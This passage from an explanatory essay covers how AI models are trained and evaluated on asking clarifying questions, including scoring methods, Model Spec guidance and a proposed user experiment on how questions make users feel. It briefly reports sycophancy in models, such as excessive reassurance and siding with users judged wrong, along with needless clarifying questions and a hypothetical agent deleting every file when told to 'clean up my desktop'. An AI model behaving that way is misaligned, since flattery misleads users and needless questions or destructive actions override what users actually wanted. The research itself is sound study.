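5. Score each clarifying question by the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Score the direct answer the same way.
6. Rank the replies. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.
7. Train the model on pairs of replies, making the higher-ranked one more likely and the lower-ranked one less likely.

The score in the fifth step is:

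score = (1/k) × Σ match(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here k is the number of simulated users, yᵢ is the answer user i wanted, and ŷᵢ is the answer they got. The match is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, three simulated users ask, "Who is the highest-paid football player?" One means soccer, one American football and one Australian rules football.

| Reply | Users who get the right answer | Score |
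|---|---|---|
| The name of a soccer player | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| "Do you mean this year or last year?" | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| "Soccer or American football?" | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| "Which kind of football?" | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

Asking about the year doesn't distinguish between the three users, so the model still answers about soccer. Because the question only ties with the direct answer, it loses. Asking "Soccer or American football?" does better, but it leaves out the third user, as an incomplete list of files would.

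Zhang and colleagues trained three small models this way and tested them on 1,960 questions. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model gives most of the accepted answers and few wrong ones. A version of Llama 3 that always answered directly scored 24.8. A version that always asked, trained with a standard reward model built from ratings of single replies, scored 30.9, and the version trained with the new method scored 36.5. The other two models improved similarly, which supports the idea that rating single replies undervalues good questions.

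But some of the improvement may come from the simulated users. The model that played them had the answer each user was hoping for, while a real person asking a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still include hints. Scores also rose on questions with only one accepted answer, from 31.2 to 42.9 with Llama 3, even though those questions had no ambiguity to clear up.

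The method was also better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let a model choose between asking and answering, the Llama 2 version asked in 56% of cases. Its choices matched human judgements about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from asking at random at the same rate. Training favoured answering when both options scored equally but did not otherwise penalise unnecessary questions, so a model would learn to ask whenever asking helped even one more simulated user.

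### Scoring a whole conversation

CollabLLM, the specially trained assistant in the writing experiment, learned from a broader score. During training, a simulated user continued the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, and the score covered the conversation as a whole:

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

The measure of task success depends on the job. For coding, it is whether the finished code works. Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

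Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who wants a short program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote the program immediately, but also removed punctuation and common words without being asked. CollabLLM asked which method of splitting the user preferred and how to handle errors. A judge who looked only at helpfulness preferred the immediate program. Both replies scored zero when the code was checked at that point, because the ordinary model's program was wrong and CollabLLM hadn't written one yet. CollabLLM's reply scored clearly higher only when the score included two or three further turns.

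In the writing experiment, people were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the unmodified assistant and spent 10.4% less time. One participant liked that it raised things "you never thought of". Another complained of having to repeat information. The training also changed how the assistant made suggestions and guided the writing, so these results can't be attributed to its questions alone.

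A separate test shows that a model that asks for clarification more often when a question is ambiguous can also do so more often when it is clear. On a set of questions that people had labelled as clear or ambiguous, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked unnecessarily on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

The length penalty is the part of this score that comes closest to measuring the burden on the user, but it covers only reading and typing. It would slightly favour "You didn't say which file" over "The folder has two March files. Which one?" because the first is shorter, even though it implies blame. The engagement rating could correct for this if the judge noticed the tone, but it could also reward questions just for keeping the conversation going.

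### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). By early 2025 the heading had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*), which gave models the second option of stating their assumptions.

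The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) connects asking with the risk of doing damage. If a user says "clean up my desktop", a model might delete every file. To avoid this, OpenAI tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate". This is close to expected regret, but without a formula or threshold.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec again in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection describes how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding. Using context well could make some questions unnecessary, but a model could also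 guess wrong with more confidence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Rules like these don't guarantee that a model will ask when it should. GPT-4o scored only 25% on RIFTS in 2025, the year after OpenAI first published its advice to ask clarifying questions when necessary.

The headings from 2024 and 2025 cover when to ask, but words such as "necessary" and "appropriate" leave most of that decision to the model's judgement. A model could follow both headings and still blame the user by writing "You didn't say which March file. Which one?" The 2026 revision drops most of the detailed guidance on style but adds a default about following relevant social norms. That could discourage such wording if the model recognises that it blames the user.

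## How can an evaluation measure the social cost of a question?

An evaluation can measure the social cost of a clarifying question by recording what the user does next, how the user felt about being asked, and whether the work came out right. Most benchmarks for clarifying questions record only the last, so they can't distinguish a question that users answer happily from one that gets the same answer but annoys them.

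### What clarification benchmarks leave out

Researchers usually score whether the model asked when it should have, and whether asking improved the answer. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, first checks whether a model correctly decides that a request needs clarification. It then scores each question 1 if it asks about the right thing and 0 if it doesn't, and averages the scores. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns the missing details into a checklist. It rewards models for correct answers, for covering the checklist and for keeping the interaction efficient.

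A few benchmarks also score the question itself. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a phone, a judge model rates each question on whether it is specific, answerable and offers the available options. The agents did well, and the paper concludes that they are weak at deciding whether to ask a question, not at wording it. But none of the three criteria covers whether the question blames the user. "You didn't say which March file. The budget or the invoices?" would presumably get full marks on all three. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) adds a score for appropriate language, but a model assigns that score too.

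Benchmarks that account for the user's burden mostly assume its size. *IDRBench* (2026), a test for research agents, tells the model that each question may burden the user and slow the work, and limits it to two questions at a time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) speculates about the burden from conversations with simulated users. Ta and colleagues penalise redundant questions and count those that don't correspond to anything the simulated user could clarify. These approaches discourage pointless questions, which people do dislike, but no user reported how burdensome the questions were.

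### Three levels of measurement

The first level is the transcript, where researchers can apply Kendrick's test and see from the reply how the user took the question. A user who answers "Which March file?" with "The budget" treats it as a request for information, while a user who answers "The one we've been working on all morning" also defends their wording.

Sometimes what a question was about becomes clear only in a later turn. Albert and de Ruiter mention a mother who initiates repair on her child's request and grants the request once the child says "please", so the problem was manners and not hearing. In another example, Anne tells Stuart what they have to eat for dinner, and he guesses at what she means. She confirms his guess, but starts to explain her plan at length only after he repeats her "Yes" as a question. Coding only her first reply would record a simple confirmation, so an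 evaluation should look at the first two user turns after the model's question.

Albert and de Ruiter also point out that analysts can't see people's motives unless people mention them, and that conversation analysts have traditionally been wary of coding a practice before they understand it. Researchers should therefore read a sample of real replies before settling on categories. They also need another source of evidence to identify users who answer "The budget" but resent the question without saying so.

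Ratings, the second level of measurement, can capture a question's social cost, but existing questionnaires cover effort better than blame. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people rate a customer-service agent on how many questions it asked and how much effort they took to answer, but not on whether they felt like criticism. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) has a useful item on whether participants spent effort on steps that didn't help them.

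General workload scales may be too blunt for this purpose. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people described the social media feed they wanted either to an AI interviewer or through a structured manual process. On a scale from 0 to 20, frustration averaged 3.4 with the interviewer and 4.0 without it. When everyone scores near the bottom, a mildly insulting question has little room to show up. A single rating of frustration also can't separate feeling blamed from being kept waiting. Three statements, each rated from 1 to 7, would do better:

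- "The question suggested that I had been unclear." (blame)
- "The assistant should have worked this out without asking me." (imposition)
- "Answering the question took effort." (effort)

The third level is behaviour, measured by how many rounds it takes to resolve the problem, how many users give up, and how many errors they accept. Ratings can't replace these measures. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, users were less likely to catch a planted mistake when it was on a topic the assistant had asked about, yet they rated those answers 0.28 points more useful on average than answers with the mistake elsewhere.

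### An experiment with the March file

The following design uses all three levels. Participants spend ten minutes finishing a March budget in a practice workspace. They then learn that a colleague, Anna Berg, needs the file, and ask a model to send it to her. They write this request themselves, so that they can take the model's clarifying question as a comment on their own wording.

Some participants will write "the March budget", which leaves nothing to clarify. The software leaves them out and randomly assigns everyone who wrote something like "the March file" to one of six groups, or arms. Because assignment happens after the message is written, the groups should start with similar requests.

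Each participant sees one of three questions: "Can you clarify?", "Which March file?" or "The March budget?" As the question appears, a panel opens to show what is in the folder. For half the participants, the folder holds a March budget and a March invoice list, so the question is needed. For the other half, it holds only the budget, so the question is unnecessary. The request and the delay stay the same, and only the question and the folder's contents change.

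If the model always guessed right, the evaluation would make guessing look better than it is. In the arm where the guess is needed, the model should therefore sometimes guess wrong, by asking "The March invoices?", about as often as a real model would.

Once the model has the answer, it shows a draft email with the file attached, and the participant can send it or ask for changes. Every draft contains one planted mistake. Half have an out-of-date version of the budget attached, which is closely related to the question, and the other half are addressed to a different Anna. A seventh group gets the same drafts without being asked a question, as a baseline for how many mistakes people catch. Researchers should count only the mistakes that participants name, since an irritated participant might reject a draft without reading it.

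The ratings come last, with the model's question displayed again. Asking about blame earlier could prompt people to think about it before they check the draft.

### The coding sheet

Li and colleagues' taxonomy of refusals is a good template for coding how a question affects the user's face. Its three layers record what the model did, what reason it gave, and which features it added, such as an apology or a criticism of the request. The reason matters most here, because a clarifying question can shift responsibility just as the reason for a refusal can. The first three rows of this sheet adapt those layers.

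| What to code | Codes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Asks; acts; acts and states an assumption | "Which March file?" (asks) |
| Apparent source of the trouble | Not stated; circumstances; model; user | "The folder has two March files" (circumstances); "You didn't say which" (user) |
| Added features | Apology; reason for asking; criticism; praise | "Sorry, which file?" (apology) |
| Format | Open request; restricted request; candidate understanding; list | "The March budget?" (candidate understanding) |
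| Part of the request located | Yes; no | "Can you clarify?" (no) |
| User answers | Yes; partly; no | "The budget" (yes) |
| User justifies | Yes; no | "I called it that because it's the one I just finished" (yes) |
| User objects | Yes; no | "You shouldn't need to ask me that" (yes) |
| User repeats the request | Yes; no | "Send Anna the March file" (yes) |
| User leaves | Yes; no | No reply, or an unrelated request (yes) |

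The last five rows describe the user's next two turns, and more than one can apply. For example, a user who replies "The budget, obviously, there's only one" both answers and objects. A reply counts as defensive if the user justifies or objects.

In the needless arms, "There's only one March file" accurately describes the folder, so some objections will come from people who aren't hurt. Needless questions are therefore expected to draw more objections than needed ones, and researchers should compare formats separately within the needed arms and within the needless arms.

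An evaluation also needs a firm rule for distinguishing answering from defending. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had a model label how people and simulated users reacted when an assistant disagreed with them. The codebook separated pushback from repairs such as "I meant ...". Claude reread 40 of the simulated repairs and judged that 19 insisted on the original request in other words. Counting every repair as pushback would have erased the study's main result. In the file experiment, "I meant the budget" could be a plain answer or a complaint. A workable rule is to code such a reply as an answer unless the user adds something the model doesn't need in order to continue.

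### How many people to recruit

Suppose 20% of people reply defensively to "Can you clarify?" and 10% to "The March budget?" The number needed in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.2 and 0.1. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference if the formats are equally good. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per arm. Six arms need 1,200 people, and the group without a question brings the total to 1,400.

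These rates are guesses, but Huang's data make them plausible. Among people who replied to ChatGPT in a large public collection of conversations, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant clearly challenged something they had said, compared with 8.2% after it agreed with them. A clarifying question is usually milder than a clear challenge, though. When Huang took a random sample of 50 challenges instead, only 8–10% of people pushed back. The required number changes quickly with the assumptions:

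| What the experiment should detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| A fall from 20% to 10% | About 200 |
| A fall from 10% to 5% | About 430 |
| A fall from 20% to 15% | About 900 |
| A fall from 20% to 10% for needless questions, when needed ones stay at 10% in both formats | About 340 |

The last row applies if researchers want to show that wording makes more difference when the question is needless, which requires comparing two differences. They should also name their main comparison in advance. If they test all three pairs of formats and correct for the added risk of false positives, they need about 260 people per arm even to detect the fall from 20% to 10%.

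Anyone who leaves without replying should stay in the total. Otherwise a question that drives away the most annoyed users would seem to produce fewer defensive replies. But paid participants have a reason to finish, so the experiment would probably understate how often people abandon a real chat.

### Finding repair automatically

In this experiment the researchers write the questions, so they know each one's format. To study ordinary chat logs, they would first have to find the repairs, and programs that do this are less reliable than their best results suggest.

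In *Mm, Wat?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) trained a program to find repair initiations in recordings of Dutch pairs matching unfamiliar objects. It reached 94.6 out of 100 on F1, which is lowered by both missed repairs and false alarms. But the researchers had selected roughly equal numbers of repairs and other turns, and repairs are much rarer in real conversation. In *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026), they tested the same method on the recordings with repairs at their natural frequency, and the score fell to 69.2. Adding facial expressions, gaze and gestures raised it to 79.6, but these cues are not available in a typed chat.

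Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general-purpose AI model that hadn't been trained for the task, scored 54.1 on the Dutch recordings and 35.4 on a French set, though larger, stronger models may do much better. Text was the most useful signal in both languages, which is encouraging for chat. But the trained program had trouble telling open requests, restricted requests and guesses apart, scoring about 68 in both languages. The French result varied widely between tests because seven hours of French talk contained only 47 repairs.

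These programs look for people signalling trouble to each other. An AI model's clarifying questions are probably easier to find because most end in a question mark and appear instead of an answer. Defensive replies are harder to recognise, and evaluations need human coders most for that task.

### Human and model coders

Coders usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

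κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when a code is rare. If two coders each mark 10% of replies as defensive at random, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both choose "not defensive". Coders who use the code at that rate and agree on 90% of replies have a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44.

People can code wording very consistently if the definitions are clear. Li and colleagues revised their taxonomy over three rounds of practice coding. Two of them then independently coded 100 responses, agreeing perfectly on what the model did and why, with an average kappa of 0.95 on the added features. A model judge matched the agreed human labels well on apologies (0.93) and fairly well on criticism of the request (0.79). It did worse on suggestions that another course of action would be better (0.59), where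 the criticism is only implied. A model judge may also struggle with clarifying questions, because any blame in "Which March file?" is implied too.

Users' reactions are harder to code than a model's phrasing, and people struggle with such judgements too. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree. Agreement between a judge model and a person on what happened to the disputed claim had a kappa of 0.52, and agreement between two people was hardly better, at 0.54. On the replies where both people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time with four categories, but 85.2% when the researchers merged these into keeping or dropping the claim. This is a good reason to combine "justifies" and "objects" into one category for the main comparison. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), on evaluative language, also reports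 moderate agreement at best across all its categories, and people did worst on judgements of behaviour.

A model judge can also measure the wrong thing. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers checked a model's labels for whether conversations had completed their task, and their agreement with the model was low (kappas of 0.29 and 0.12). The model was mostly detecting whether the user had a concrete task to complete, which a user who just types "Hi" does not. The sample deliberately included many rare cases, and the researchers estimate that across all conversations, one of them would agree with the model 72% of the time and the other 81%. But an evaluation of social cost has to get rare cases right, such as users giving up in annoyance.

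Missed cases also mean the experiment needs more participants. Huang's judge found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public test set. If a judge missed the same share of defensive replies in the file experiment but raised no false alarms, a real fall from 20% to 10% would be measured as a fall from 9% to 4.5%. Detecting it would take about 480 people per arm instead of 200. With 1,400 participants, having two people read every reply without knowing which question came before it is cheaper than recruiting more participants. They can code the questions separately.

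### What 250,000 conversations can and can't show

Chat logs offer far larger samples than experiments. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic's software labelled the conversations and the researchers saw only grouped results. They found friction, defined as anything that slows a user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42% of those, both the user and the model contributed, typically because the user left something out and the model then misread the request.

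The user's tone is a poor measure of social cost because it hardly varies. The software classed users as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. "Blunt" means terse commands or bare requests with no softening, so a cooperative answer such as "The budget" counts as blunt. Rudeness is more informative but rare. If a bad question doubled its rate from 0.9% to 1.8%, an experiment would need about 2,600 people per arm to detect the increase.

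Users' behavior after friction is more useful. In 49.7% of the conversations with friction, users repaired the problem directly, for example by correcting the model, and in 22.3% they reworded or repeated the request. Others abandoned the topic or pressed the model to carry on. These categories resemble the last five rows of the coding sheet, so the study suggests that researchers can sort replies this way on a large scale.

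The study can't isolate the effect of clarifying questions. Its definition of friction includes "clarification loops", so a useful question could count as friction, and so could the kind of misunderstanding it prevents. The grouped data don't show which reply followed which question. And the researchers checked each label against their own judgement on only ten conversations from another source, rewriting the instructions until the model agreed with them on all ten.

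Friction can also be useful. When users challenged the model's reasoning, it led to a clearer or better result in 81.5% of cases. A user who objects, "There's only one March file," may be annoyed but has also helped the model. An evaluation should therefore treat defensive replies as a sign of how users took a question, and consider them alongside what happened next.

### Can simulated users show irritation?

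Simulated users can write irritated messages, but they don't reliably do so in the situations that irritate people. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play customers in a standard test of airline and shop assistants, and compared them with 31 models playing the same customers. The people sometimes wrote things like "This is ridiculous". The models used less accusatory language and often tried another approach. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's.

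This made the assistant look better than it was. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who also rated it higher for seeming human and for whether they would use it again. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some features more realistic but made it less like them overall. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* did use impatient simulated users, but training on them gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were also impatient.

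Huang found a different fault in simulated users. Real users pushed back more often when the assistant challenged them than when it agreed, but the main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. The simulator reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator playing that user explained why the argument was wrong.

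A simulator like this might object to "Which March file?" because the folder holds only one, and accept "You didn't say which March file" because it is true. It would then detect needless questions but miss wording that blames the user. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users in how much a challenge changed their reactions, but they pushed back too often overall. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50% of challenges, compared with 21.4% for real users in the same conversations.

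Zhou and colleagues found simulators that were too agreeable, and Huang found several that argued too much. The tasks and models differed, which suggests that the amount of irritation depends heavily on the choice of simulator. Simulated users are still useful for testing the software before the file experiment and for finding models that get stuck in loops of questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. Only results from people should count as measures of felt blame.

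### When a lower cost is a worse result

A model can avoid every defensive reply by never asking anything. If developers rewarded low social cost alone, training could push models towards guessing silently, which they already tend to do. It could also teach them to stop disagreeing with users.

Cheng and colleagues built a framework, ELEPHANT, to test for this opposite failure. They treat excessive protection of the user's face as a kind of sycophancy and measure five behaviours, including reassuring the user, hedging, and accepting a questionable premise. When asked for advice, the models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of responses, compared with 22% for people, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. In real disputes where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 42% of the time.

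Some wording would therefore improve one score and worsen the other. "I may well be missing something, but could you possibly mean the budget?" is softer than "The March budget?", so it might make the user feel less blamed, but ELEPHANT could count it as indirect language. Cheng and colleagues also found that the human preference data used to train models already rewards sycophancy, so rewarding models for not causing offence would add to that bias.

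The remedy is to report social cost together with task success and error detection, and not to merge them into one score. This invented example compares three models on the file task:

| Model | Defensive replies per 100 tasks | Right file attached | Planted mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 1 | 70% | 37% |
| Asks every time, warmly and at length | 4 | 94% | 24% |
| Asks briefly when two files match | 6 | 95% | 36% |

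The first model has the lowest social cost but attaches the wrong file in nearly a third of tasks. The second pleases users, who then check less. The third gets the most defensive replies, but it is the one most people would want to use. Researchers could keep a low social cost from deciding the result by setting limits in advance, for example that a new format must not reduce either of the other measures by more than five percentage points.

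The table counts defensive replies per task because counting them per question can reverse a ranking. A model that asks in 10 of 100 tasks and gets two defensive replies has a rate of 20% per question. A model that asks in all 100 and gets ten has a rate of 10% per question, even though it drew five times as many defensive replies. An evaluation should report both the per-task and per-question rates.

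Task success also needs careful measurement, because automatic checks can differ from people's judgments. In the customer-service test, people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. They also considered 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. In the file experiment, the software can check whether the right version reached the right Anna, but participants should also say whether they got what they wanted.

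A sensible target for social cost is the level that a human assistant's questions would produce, which isn't zero. Cheng and colleagues similarly compare models with human advisers because some protection of face is normal. In the file experiment, human assistants could handle the same requests by chat, and the rate of defensive replies in those chats would serve as the baseline.

The test should also include requests that a good assistant would question or refuse, such as the one to send Anna's medical report to her landlord. A user may well respond defensively when the model declines, and the model should not lose marks for that. It should fail if it sends the report without objection, even if the user found the exchange pleasant.
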